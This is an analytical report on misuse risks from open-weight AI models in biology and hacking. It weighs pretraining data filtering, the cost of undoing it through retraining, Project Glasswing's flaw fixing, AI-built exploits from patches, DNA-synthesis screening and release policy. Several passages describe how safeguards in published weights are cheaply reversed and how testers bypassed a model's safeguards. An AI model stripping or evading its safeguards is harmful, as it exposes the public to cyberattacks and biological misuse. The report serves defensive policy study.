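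A better estimate of the lag should be possible. In June 2026, SecureBio launched a public dashboard that covers models from nine companies and includes an overall biology index, calculated with the same method as Epoch's general index. Developers also rely heavily on question sets that outsiders can compare across models. Epoch AI's *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk* found that such sets made up about 40% of Anthropic's biological risk evaluations, 50% of OpenAI's and 80% of Google DeepMind's in the reports it reviewed. But a lag based on these scores could be short even if open models were much further behind at guiding someone through months of laboratory work.

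### From trials of closed models to open ones

The main laboratory trial used closed models from mid-2025. An open model that later reaches the same scores might help people about as much, and there is some evidence for this. In the gpt-oss study, gpt-oss and OpenAI's closed model o4-mini scored similarly on general tests and also on biology tests. The trial's models also ran without filters, so they were closer to a downloaded model than to the closed service the public uses.

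But two models can match on one test and differ greatly on another. CAISI's scores for GLM-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.8 are a good example:

| CAISI test | GLM-5.2 (open) | Claude Opus 4.8 (closed) |
|---|---|---|
| Graduate-level science questions | 91.4% | 90.9% |
| Science olympiad problems | 74.5% | 79.5% |
| Rewriting software in another language | 41.7% | 60.7% |
| ExploitBench | 21.4% | 38.1% |

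The models did about equally well on the graduate-level questions, but the closed model was far ahead on longer practical tasks. A novice in a laboratory needs correct facts, but also a model that can keep track of a project over weeks and work out why an experiment failed. Short science questions don't test those last two abilities.

The released gpt-oss scores about as well as o4-mini on biology questions, but it can't read images, which can limit its practical use in a lab. Liu and colleagues had o4-mini direct a laboratory robot in three experiments that joined pieces of DNA from a standard commercial kit, and all three succeeded. o4-mini worked partly from photographs of the robot's equipment, so gpt-oss couldn't have done the job in the same way. Most of the AI group in the novice trial also uploaded photographs, which a model without vision couldn't have used.

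The trial's failure to detect an overall benefit is even less informative about open models, because a new open model may be better than the closed models of mid-2025. If a later trial found that a closed model gave large uplift, however, that would be a useful warning that open models might soon do the same.

Researchers could test the inference directly by including both an open model and a closed model with similar biology scores in their next laboratory trial. If the participants using each model did about equally well in a large enough trial, developers would have better grounds for using trials of closed models to judge open releases.

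## Whether dangerous abilities can be left out of published weights

Training-data filtering, which leaves dangerous material out of what a model learns from, should work better in biology than in hacking. Some hazardous biology is specialised knowledge that appears in a fairly small number of recognisable documents, and a model doesn't need it to write emails or computer programs. Hacking relies more on general programming skill. A model that can read a large program and work out why it crashes is already some way towards exploiting the crash, and developers earn money from that skill. The *International AI Safety Report*'s update on technical safeguards uses coding as its example of an ability that is both valuable and open to misuse.

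If this hypothesis is right, filtering the training data should sharply reduce a model's knowledge of hazardous biology without affecting much else. Filtering out hacking material should either leave most of the model's hacking ability in place or damage its ordinary coding. Researchers have tested the first prediction fairly carefully, but the main evidence on the second is one company's account of its own model.

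### A model that never read the hazardous papers

In the central biology study, *Deep Ignorance* (2025), O'Brien and colleagues trained language models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch. For some of the models, they first removed text about biology that has both peaceful and harmful uses from the training data. There was too much text for people to read, so they built a filter with several stages, including a classifier, a program that learns to sort documents into types.

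As the hypothesis predicts, the filtered models did poorly on questions about hazardous biology but about as well as unfiltered models on tests of general ability. However, the questions were only a proxy for dangerous ability. To measure how much filtering reduces a model's usefulness in a laboratory, researchers would need an uplift trial that gave some participants a filtered model and others an unfiltered version.

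Protections trained into open weights can often be undone, so O'Brien and colleagues also tested tamper resistance, or how hard a safeguard is to reverse. Their filtered models withstood up to 10,000 steps of hostile retraining on about 300 million tokens (words or pieces of words). According to *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues, 2026), reversing this kind of filtering takes orders of magnitude more computing than reversing protections added after a model's initial training.

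O'Brien and colleagues found that even without retraining, a filtered model could use hazardous information when someone supplied it. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of safety research, points out that a model can also find missing information by searching online, which had already helped gpt-oss in OpenAI's biology tests.

This limit probably matters more for experts than for novices. An expert knows which papers to give the model, while a novice may not know they exist. But a model that searches well would find some of them for the novice, so filtering protects less as search tools improve. Filtering works best for information that is hard to find online.

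Filters also miss harmful passages, and the *International AI Safety Report* notes that developers can't easily make sure they have removed every one from such large collections of text. Even a perfect filter might not be enough, because a model may be able to work out a missing fact from others that the filter left in. According to *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (Rathi and Radford, 2026), early language models sometimes seemed to have knowledge that was not in their training data.

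### Models of proteins and genomes

Some of the most useful AI models in biology are trained on biological sequences instead of ordinary text. A protein language model learns patterns in the amino acid chains that make up proteins, and a genomic model does the same with DNA. Scientists use them to predict how changes to a protein will affect it, or to design new proteins. Developers typically publish the weights, and the models are much smaller than leading chatbots, so more people can run and modify them.

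The training data for biological sequence models should be easy to filter. Public databases label each sequence with the organism it came from, so a developer can leave out a whole group of viruses without judging millions of documents. The developers of Evo 2, an open genomic model, left out the genomes of viruses that infect eukaryotes, a group that includes animals, plants and fungi. The developers of ESM3-open, an open protein model, left out a large set of viral proteins.

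ESM3-open's developers found that excluding viral data from training made the model substantially worse at predicting the effects of changes to viral proteins, but hardly any worse with other proteins. The effect of the exclusion in Evo 2 is harder to judge, because nobody knows how well the model would have done if the data had been included.

Maiwald and colleagues, who include researchers at AISI and the biosecurity organisation SecureBio, ran a more systematic test. They trained protein models of five sizes, from 8 million to 3 billion parameters, with and without viral proteins in the training data. Filtering out viral proteins made the models worse at modelling them and left performance on other proteins almost unchanged. The effect was larger in the larger models, mainly because unfiltered models improved faster with size. When predicting the effects of mutations in viral proteins,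 filtered models improved only 36% as much as unfiltered ones between the smallest size and the largest. For other proteins, they improved 99% as much.

The results behind those averages varied a lot. One family of viruses accounted for most of the loss, and it was the only one for which the researchers could be confident that the largest filtered model had become worse at predicting mutations. Filtering also seemed to do less damage to predictions of whether a protein would stay stable, probably because a model can learn about stability from any protein, viral or not. As with programming, a model can therefore learn some biological abilities from harmless examples.

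The filtering was also cheap to reverse. Maiwald and colleagues restored the largest model's lost performance with about $80 of computing. They conclude that filtering is moderately effective at weakening a protein model's performance on viruses, but does not stop someone with a modest budget and the relevant data from restoring it. So even when the dangerous material is easy to identify, leaving it out only temporarily protects against a capable person.

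### What Moonshot left out of Kimi K3.1 Pro

In October 2026 Moonshot said it had deliberately weakened the hacking ability of Kimi K3.1 Pro before publishing the weights. The model's ability to find and exploit flaws had kept rising as Moonshot extended its training. According to *Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Maier, 2026), Moonshot traced the rise to security material in the general training data and security tasks among the problems the model practised on. It removed both and kept the general coding tasks.

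Moonshot then tried the model on an unpublished in-house test, which uses recently disclosed flaws in real software, such as the core of Linux, with normal defences switched on. The model gets the source code and a short hint, and has three attempts to exploit the flaw and run code of its own choosing. The released model solved 81.0% of the tasks, and a version trained on the unfiltered data solved 90.5%. Constantin (2026), in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*, gives two more scores from the same test.

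| Model | Score on Moonshot's test | Tasks solved, if there were 21 |
|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3 | 33.3% | 7 |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, as released | 81.0% | 17 |
| DeepSeek V4.1-Flash (open) | 85.7% | 18 |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, unfiltered | 90.5% | 19 |

The last column is inferred from the percentages. All four scores exactly fit a test with 21 tasks, though a multiple of 21, such as 42 or 63, would also fit. If there were only 21 tasks, the filter's whole measured effect was two tasks, which could easily be chance.

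Even at face value, the filter's effect is modest. Kimi K3.1 Pro gained about 48 percentage points over Kimi K3 and would have gained about 57 without the filter, so filtering removed roughly a sixth of the improvement. The effect looks larger when measured by the failure rate over three attempts, which doubled from 9.5% to 19%, but an attacker can keep trying. If attempts were independent, the released model would succeed within six attempts about 96% of the time, more often than the unfiltered version did within three. Real attempts aren't fully independent, so the extra tries would help less.

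In later tests by AISI, the released model's remaining hacking ability matched that of Claude Mythos 5. AISI had no unfiltered version to compare it with, so the tests don't show how much ability Moonshot had removed.

Moonshot had reasons to want to look careful. *Moonshot Curbs Hacking Ability In New Kimi Model* (2026) reports that, a week earlier, the Chinese government had proposed banning exports of AI technology for generating malware. The White House had also accused the company in July of using banned chips. But a company that only wanted good publicity would probably not have published such a small reduction. Maier calls the result a rare comparison with and without filtering, and suggests that other developers could report the same comparison.

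Moonshot said it did not want its open weights to "extend the absolute frontier of cyber capability". It argued that Kimi K3.1 Pro met this standard because closed models that had been public for at least three months were still better. This is a weaker standard than adding no marginal risk, since many people who want to misuse a model can't get past a closed model's safeguards. The filter may have made a small difference to how Kimi K3.1 Pro compares with other open models. Without it, the model would have scored above DeepSeek V4.1-Flash on Moonshot's test instead of below it.

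### Whether the two fields really differ

Filtering removed much of a language model's hazardous biological knowledge with little loss of its other abilities, but it left most of Kimi K3.1 Pro's hacking ability in place. These results seem to fit the hypothesis well, but the comparison isn't fair.

O'Brien and colleagues filtered the data before training began. Moonshot AI could not do that because, according to its *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog*, Kimi K3.1 Pro is a further-trained version of Kimi K3. Whatever Kimi K3 had learned about security was still in the weights when Moonshot began filtering. A developer that removed security material from the start of training might weaken hacking ability much more.

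The two tests also measured different things. The biology test consisted of questions that a model will usually get wrong if it has never read the relevant facts. Moonshot's test required the model to carry out a task, given the source code and a hint. That is closer to the open-book conditions in which filtered biology models could also use hazardous information. If Moonshot had only asked about obscure hacking techniques, its filter might have looked much more effective.

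Kimi K3.1 Pro is also several hundred times larger than the models in *Deep Ignorance*. In the protein study, filtering was more effective in larger models, and Rathi and Radford found the same in language models with up to 1.8 billion parameters. Nobody knows whether this holds for models with trillions of parameters.

A better test would be to train four versions of the same model: one on unfiltered data, one without hazardous biology, one without security material, and one without either. Researchers would then give all four the same questions and practical tasks in both fields, along with ordinary coding and science tests to measure how much each filter weakened the model's other abilities. Doing this with a leading model would be extremely expensive, but a developer could do it with a small one.

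The more useful distinction may be between specialised knowledge and general skill, since both fields involve both. Growing cells and joining pieces of DNA are routine in medical research, and developers want their models to help with them. Novices in the main laboratory trial struggled with this kind of ordinary work, and a filter that removed only hazardous documents would leave most of a model's help with it intact. Biology still looks better suited to filtering than hacking does, because it contains more specialised knowledge that few legitimate users need, but filtering wouldn't remove everything an attacker could use.

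The *International AI Safety Report* similarly says that filtering may work better against complex harms, such as helping someone develop a weapon, than against simple ones, such as writing offensive text. A model needs many specific facts to help develop a weapon, but it can write offensive text by recombining ordinary language.

### What a removable safeguard is worth

Researchers, companies and government institutes met in Singapore in May 2026, and more than 100 contributors from 13 countries later agreed on a statement of research priorities. The contributors describe filtering training data as the safeguard that is currently hardest to remove from an open model. They want developers to share filters for content relevant to biological and chemical weapons. Their priorities for hacking focus on harder tests, better tools for defenders and faster repairs, and don't include such filters.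 They also say that nobody can rely on prevention alone once weights are public.

Sceptics of tamper resistance think that removing even the best safeguard is far too cheap. Maiwald and colleagues estimate that reversing the filtering in *Deep Ignorance* would cost about $50 in computing. That is trivial compared with the other costs of making a biological weapon.

The cost of removing a safeguard is also likely to fall. Suppose removal needs to cost an attacker at least $10,000 for the next three years. If better hardware makes computing 1.4 times cheaper each year, removal must cost about $27,000 today (10,000 × 1.4³). If better training methods bring the total improvement to 4.2 times a year, as some estimates suggest, it must cost about $740,000 today. The cost of training an unfiltered model from scratch, which is also falling, sets an upper limit because nobody would pay more than that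 to restore a filtered model's missing abilities.

Larger models might offer better protection. In the protein study, the largest model was 20 times the size of a 150-million-parameter one and took roughly 30 to 80 times as much computing to restore. If the $50 estimate for a 6.9-billion-parameter language model rose only in proportion to size, restoring a trillion-parameter model would cost about $7,000, which falls short of both targets. If the cost rose faster than size, as it did overall in the protein models, a trillion-parameter model might meet the lower target. These estimates extrapolate far beyond a few small experiments, so they mainly show how much the level of protection depends on a trend that researchers have only begun to measure.

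The usual reply is that retraining a model takes more than computing power. Maiwald and colleagues point out that their estimate assumes someone already has suitable data, and that some people don't know how to retrain a model. For a novice, finding an expert may be a bigger obstacle than the $50 computing cost. Sceptics answer that AI agents are getting better at this kind of engineering, so a novice may soon be able to get that help from another model.

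Sharing is a more serious problem for the reply, because only one person has to reverse the filter. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 1,000 people would misuse an unfiltered model and only 50 of them could reverse a filter. If none of the 50 shares a modified copy, filtering stops 950 people. If one of them publishes a copy and 400 of the others find it, filtering stops only 550. That would still be a large reduction, but it depends on modified copies being hard to find, which depends partly on whether hosting sites take them down.

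Safeguards that eventually fail can still give people time to prepare other defenses. If a filter delays most misuse by a year, for example, governments have another year to improve the screening of DNA orders. Developers can also combine filtering with other protections. O'Brien and colleagues found that filtering complemented circuit-breaking, which trains a model so that its internal processing breaks down when it starts to produce something harmful.

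A developer that filters alone can hold back only what its own model would have added to the unfiltered open models already available. Holding back more would require most developers of leading open models to filter too, and to start before any of them published a model with the ability they wanted to leave out.

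## Whether defenders can use the delay

If developers can't reliably keep dangerous abilities out of open models, defenders can still try to prepare before those models are released. For four to seven months, a new level of hacking ability exists mainly in closed models, whose developers decide who may use them. AISI describes this lag as "preparation time". Defenders with early access can look for weaknesses and fix them before anyone can download a model that would find the same ones.

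Defenders can use the delay only if the people able to fix a weakness learn about it early and the whole repair takes less time than the delay. In hacking, programmers can use a closed model to find the flaws that attackers would later exploit with an open one, and can sometimes fix a flaw in an afternoon. Biological defences take much longer to build, but a biological attacker needs physical materials, which suppliers can refuse to sell.

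### What Project Glasswing fixed

The largest attempt to use the delay so far is Project Glasswing, Anthropic's programme for sharing Claude Mythos Preview with selected defenders. According to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), the company and about 50 partners found more than 10,000 high- or critical-severity flaws in roughly the first month. Some partners repaired theirs quickly. Mozilla found and fixed 271 flaws in one version of Firefox, over ten times as many as it found in an earlier version with an older Claude model.

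Open-source software, much of which volunteers maintain, was slower to benefit. Anthropic had Mythos Preview scan more than 1,000 open-source projects, and published these figures on 22 May:

| Stage | High- or critical-severity flaws |
|---|---|
| Mythos Preview's own estimate | 6,202 |
| People had checked | 1,752 |
| People had confirmed as real and this severe | 1,094 |
| Anthropic had reported to the software's maintainers | 530 |
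| Maintainers had patched | 75 |

The 530 findings include some unchecked ones, because a few maintainers asked to see reports immediately. Other maintainers asked Anthropic to slow down. People need time to check each report, and maintainers then took two weeks on average to patch a serious flaw.

The security writer Bruce Schneier complained in *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update* (2026) that almost none of the flaws had been patched and that Anthropic wanted people to trust it without seeing the details. The Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body, looked at reports of every severity and found an even lower patch rate of about 6% (97 patches for 1,596 reported flaws).

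Those figures come from very early in the process. Developers usually get 90 days to fix a flaw before the finder publishes it, which also explains some of Anthropic's secrecy. Schneier's complaint applies more to the open-source projects than to the partners' own products, as Mozilla's 271 repairs show. But Anthropic didn't say how many flaws its partners had fixed in total, so outsiders can't tell whether Mozilla was typical.

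For a flaw that Anthropic reported on 22 May, the 90 days ended on 20 August, only about a week before Z.ai was due to publish the weights of GLM-5.3. Anthropic had still not reported another 827 confirmed serious flaws, so the maintainers of the affected software had even less time. On 29 September, Fasano and colleagues wrote that models like the one Glasswing had been preparing for "have now arrived".

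Having more people to check the findings might have made a large difference. Anthropic expected about 3,900 of the open-source flaws to prove real and serious, or roughly four per project. A project that fixed them one at a time, taking two weeks for each, would finish in eight weeks. Real flaws cluster in some projects, and volunteers have other jobs, but it still seems possible to finish the repairs themselves within a lag of four to seven months.

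Anthropic later extended the programme to about 150 more organisations in over 15 countries. Everyone else benefits only by installing the updates that result.

### From a published fix to an installed one

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a flaw affects a million machines, and that once a fix exists, half of the remaining vulnerable machines get it each month. If the fix is ready at the start of a six-month lag, about 16,000 machines are still vulnerable when the open model arrives. If finding and repairing the flaw takes the first three months, 125,000 are still vulnerable. A machine whose owner never updates it stays vulnerable however long the lag is.

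A published fix also helps attackers, who may find the flaw by comparing the software before and after the update. Defenders used to have more time before attackers could exploit a flaw this way. *Measuring LLMs' impact on N-day exploits* (Xiao, Abbott and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2020 analysis in which 16 of 25 "N-days", or flaws that are already public, took a month or more to exploit.

Their best-known example is WannaCry, malicious software that spread around the world in 2017, 59 days after Microsoft released a fix. The case shows that many organisations hadn't installed an important update after two months. It isn't good evidence of how quickly attackers can learn from a fix, because WannaCry's makers used an exploit that someone else had leaked.

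AI has made it much faster to turn a software fix into an exploit for the flaw it repairs. Xiao and colleagues gave 18 Firefox fixes to Mythos Preview, which built working exploits for eight of the flaws, although it attacked only one component of the browser. It also succeeded with eight of 21 Windows fixes without the source code, so keeping code secret offers limited protection. GLM-5.3, which anyone can download, has since done the same kind of work against complete versions of Firefox in under two days.

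Every fix Glasswing produces therefore also gives attackers a clue to the flaw, so an organisation that updates late may be in more danger for a while than if nobody had found it. Flaws are still worth finding and fixing, since attackers with good models could find many of them anyway. But finding another thousand may help less than getting existing fixes installed sooner.

Browser developers have responded by releasing updates more often. For the Firefox fixes that Xiao and colleagues studied, a median of 19 days passed between a fix becoming public and its release to users. Firefox and Chrome now ship updates every week, but Ament and colleagues doubt this is fast enough.

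A simple calculation supports them. Suppose that fixes become public at random times during the week and ship in the next weekly release. An attacker who needs two days to build an exploit would finish before the release for five out of seven fixes, and one who needs 12 hours would finish in time for 13 out of 14. Some fixes also wait longer than a week while developers test them. Ament and colleagues recommend keeping fixes private until they are ready to ship. This would remove most of the gap between publication and release, but it is harder for projects that do all their work in public.

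Browsers are also close to the best case for fast patching, because they download updates automatically and the user only has to restart them. Xiao and colleagues say that businesses typically take many weeks or months to deal with a flaw. Businesses often test updates first, because a bad one can stop important systems from working, and a hospital can't restart its equipment whenever an update arrives. Anthropic wants organisations to shorten this testing. It also recommends measures such as stricter default settings, thorough logs and a second proof of identity at login. These don't depend on any particular patch, so an organisation can adopt them during the lag without knowing which flaw an attacker will use.

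Newsroom America's *CSIS Tech Update Covers White House AI Liability Push* (2026) says a White House task force argued that existing security standards may be out of date. The task force wants regulators to give companies that have trouble keeping up at least 12 months of flexibility if they voluntarily report flaws and incidents in good faith. This could reveal problems sooner and let other companies learn from them. But 12 months is around two to three times the lag, so the policy could backfire if companies treat it as permission to postpone repairs.

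### Vaccines and disease monitoring

The first COVID-19 vaccines were developed very quickly by historical standards. Scientists published the virus's genetic sequence on 11 January 2020, and Britain's medicines regulator authorised the Pfizer-BioNTech vaccine 326 days later, on 2 December. Most people waited even longer for a dose. In 2021 the G7 countries backed a goal of having vaccines ready within 100 days of identifying a pandemic threat.

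Even 100 days would not make vaccines comparable to software patches, because vaccine developers generally have to wait until they know which disease they are fighting, while Glasswing's partners could repair flaws before anyone attacked. Six months' warning of a more capable open model therefore brings no particular vaccine closer. Governments can use the time for general preparation, such as stocking hospitals, reserving factory space and agreeing in advance how to run clinical trials.

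Defenders can also improve disease monitoring. If infections double every week, detecting an outbreak three weeks earlier means responding when an eighth as many people are infected. *Deterrence by Resilience* (Sherwood-Randall, McQuade and colleagues, 2026) treats COVID-19 as a stress test that revealed failures in existing monitoring systems. It calls for systems that run continuously and discusses who should pay for and govern them. A country that already has such a system could expand it in six months, but one starting from nothing would probably need much longer.

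### Checks on synthetic DNA

In biology, suppliers can act as a point of control, which is the main compensation for these slow defences. Laboratories often order synthetic DNA from specialised companies. In DNA-synthesis screening, the company checks both the order and the customer before shipping. The check doesn't depend on which AI model the customer used or whether its safeguards were removed. Hacking has fewer such points of control because an attacker may need little more than a computer and an internet connection.

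American screening rules have changed several times. *The Evolution of the United States Nucleic Acid Screening Policies* (2026) traces them from voluntary guidance in 2010 to an executive order that made screening a condition of federal funding. A second order, in May 2025, told agencies to revise or replace the resulting framework. ASPR, the federal health-preparedness agency, posted a notice on its *Synthetic Nucleic Acid Screening* page promising an update once the new version was ready.

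The new policy came out on 5 November 2026, 15 months late, according to *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* from the Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), a non-profit that also works on biological threats. Anyone who receives federal money for life-science research will have to buy synthetic DNA, and the machines that make it, from certified suppliers. Those suppliers must verify their customers, screen orders with software that a federal standards agency, NIST, has approved, and report suspicious orders. Researchers who break the rules can lose their funding for up to five years.

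The policy takes full effect in October 2027, 29 months after the order that called for it. This delay is roughly four to seven times the lag in hacking. Extending the requirements beyond federally funded research would take an act of Congress. NTI supports combining two bipartisan bills that would do this. The House bill dates from 31 August and has gone to committee (PolicySoup, *H.R. 10197*, 2026).

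Mandatory screening of DNA orders has unusually broad support. According to FAI's *In Support of Mandatory Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening and Recordkeeping* (2026), the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Microsoft AI signed a June letter calling for it, as did leaders of American companies that make synthetic DNA. AI companies stand to benefit, since checks at DNA suppliers move some of the burden of preventing misuse away from their models. The DNA companies' support is more striking because they would have to do the checking.

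Biosecurity experts also welcomed the November policy, with reservations. *美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定* (Wang, 2026) reports that Drew Endy of Stanford University called the move from voluntary to verified screening real progress, but wasn't sure that NIST would get the money to do its part on time. Gigi Gronvall of Johns Hopkins University considered screening necessary but only one measure among many, and wanted more spending on vaccines and hospital readiness.

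Supporters of DNA screening set their goals years ahead. *Our work to secure the bioscience supply chain* (Monrad, Janika and Tessa, 2026) sets out goals for 2030 for Sentinel Bio, a biosecurity organisation. Sentinel Bio wants more than 80% of companies that provide synthetic DNA, or the machines that make it, to screen both orders and customers. It also wants 90% of providers to recognise dangerous sequences in realistic tests. Even if it meets these goals, developers will have published many more open models by then.

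In biology, screening can keep working through several generations of models once it is in place, provided that officials update the standards. In hacking, each stronger model can find flaws that earlier ones missed, so defenders have to repeat much of the work. A head start of a few months is therefore useful in hacking every time it occurs. It matters much less in biology, unless it allows an unfinished defence to take effect before a dangerous model is released.

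### Delaying a release

A developer can give defenders more time to prepare by holding back its weights. Z.ai planned to delay GLM-5.3 for two weeks while its security partners tried the model, and Axios reports that the company wanted to strengthen its controls in the meantime. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* contrasts this with OpenAI and Anthropic, which require organisations to register before using the models most capable of building exploits and haven't set an end date for that requirement.

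The two-week delay was about as long as a maintainer takes to patch one serious flaw found by Mythos Preview. Partners could start using GLM-5.3 to examine their own software in that time, but most of the resulting fixes would not have reached users. The delay doesn't seem to have produced strong safeguards either, since Anthropic's testers easily got past the model's safeguards a month later. It probably did more to help Z.ai understand its model than to protect people from misuse.

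A similar but longer delay could help defenders against hacking considerably, because partners with early access could use the model to find and repair flaws. Biology has no comparable group that could remove the danger in a few weeks. Two weeks would be too short even to measure the danger, since the main laboratory trial of novices ran for eight weeks. The case for a delay in biology is stronger when a developer needs time for a proper trial, or when a specific safeguard is about to take effect.

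### Deciding when to withhold weights

Tse and colleagues propose a more general rule that sorts models into three zones. A developer can publish the weights of a green-zone model with ordinary precautions. A yellow-zone model calls for a restricted or gradual release, for example to vetted researchers first. The developer suspends the release of a red-zone model and evaluates it again. If someone discovers a mistake after publication, protection depends on everyone else's defences.

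Tse and colleagues set the zone by comparing a model's danger with society's ability to withstand and recover from harm. They judge the danger by what the model can do, who might misuse it and where people will run it. The same model could therefore be too dangerous to publish this year but acceptable two years later, if defences had improved enough. This makes preparation part of the decision to publish, in both hacking and biology. Their examples of useful defences include better cybersecurity infrastructure and mandatory checks on DNA orders.

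The framework is hard to apply because it requires an overall judgement but gives no figures, and the developer making that judgement usually wants to publish. Z.ai helped to write the framework, which uses the company's handling of GLM-5.3 as an example of a staged release. It is also unclear whose defences should count. Computer worms and diseases both cross borders, so a developer that considers only well-prepared countries will underestimate the danger.

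Developers could make wishful thinking less likely by naming a measurable condition for release in advance. For hacking, the condition might be that most users have installed fixes for the serious flaws the model found during testing. For biology, it might be that verified DNA screening covers most of the market. The first condition could delay a release by weeks or months, but the second might delay it until 2030. A developer that adopted both would accept a much larger commercial cost for biology, and might justify it by the scale of the possible harm.

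### What one country's restraint can achieve

Recent American policy has focused more on who publishes open models than on whether they should be published at all. On 20 November 2026 the Republican chairmen of two House committees released *China is Trying to Get U.S. Companies Addicted to Chinese AI Models* (House Select Committee on China, 2026). It names Airbnb, DoorDash and Anysphere, the company behind the coding tool Cursor, as users of Chinese open models. *US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke* (Smalley, 2026) says the companies used the models for customer assistance, coding and taking inventory.

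The chairmen compare these models to network equipment from the Chinese companies Huawei and ZTE. A House committee warned about that equipment in 2012, but carriers kept buying it because it was cheap and it worked. Removing it later took years and cost billions of dollars. The House Homeland Security Committee also worries that Chinese models may behave in ways that ordinary tests don't detect.

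Those are mainly risks to companies that use the models for lawful work. If every American company stopped using GLM-5.3, a criminal could still download it, and some defenders would lose a useful tool. The recommendations most relevant to misuse are to share information about threats and strengthen defences, which would help against hackers whichever model they used. None of the report's five main groups of recommendations is specifically about biology.

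Another recommendation is to build an American alternative to Chinese open models. A bill that advanced in Congress in September would promote American open models and publicise the risks of Chinese ones, according to The Star's *Congress advances new bill to give US edge in open-source AI race* (2026). American models might have better safeguards and more testing, but once people had downloaded the weights, an equally capable American model would pose much the same misuse risk as a Chinese one.

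The main objection to withholding weights is that developers in other countries can publish theirs. This supports Lawfare's preference for better defences over export bans, but restraint can still be useful. Restricting Mythos Preview didn't stop Z.ai from matching some of its abilities, but it gave defenders more than four months to work on the flaws Anthropic's model had found. China's proposed ban on exporting malware-generating AI suggests that it also has some interest in restraint.

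Governments may have more influence abroad in biology. *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point* (Hopkins, 2026) describes parallel efforts on DNA screening in Britain, the European Union and New Zealand. Hopkins suggests that foreign suppliers may adopt American standards to keep access to American customers, even without a treaty. Chinese AI developers also want foreign customers, but anyone can copy published weights without buying anything, so market access gives governments less control over who gets a model.

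GLM-5.3 gives a rough idea of how much time defenders can gain when one developer withholds a model's weights. If Z.ai had never published the model's weights, Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro would still have brought similar or greater hacking ability to the public in November, at most about ten weeks later. Ten weeks is long enough for ten rounds of browser updates, but the new American policy on DNA screening needs about five times as long to take full effect.
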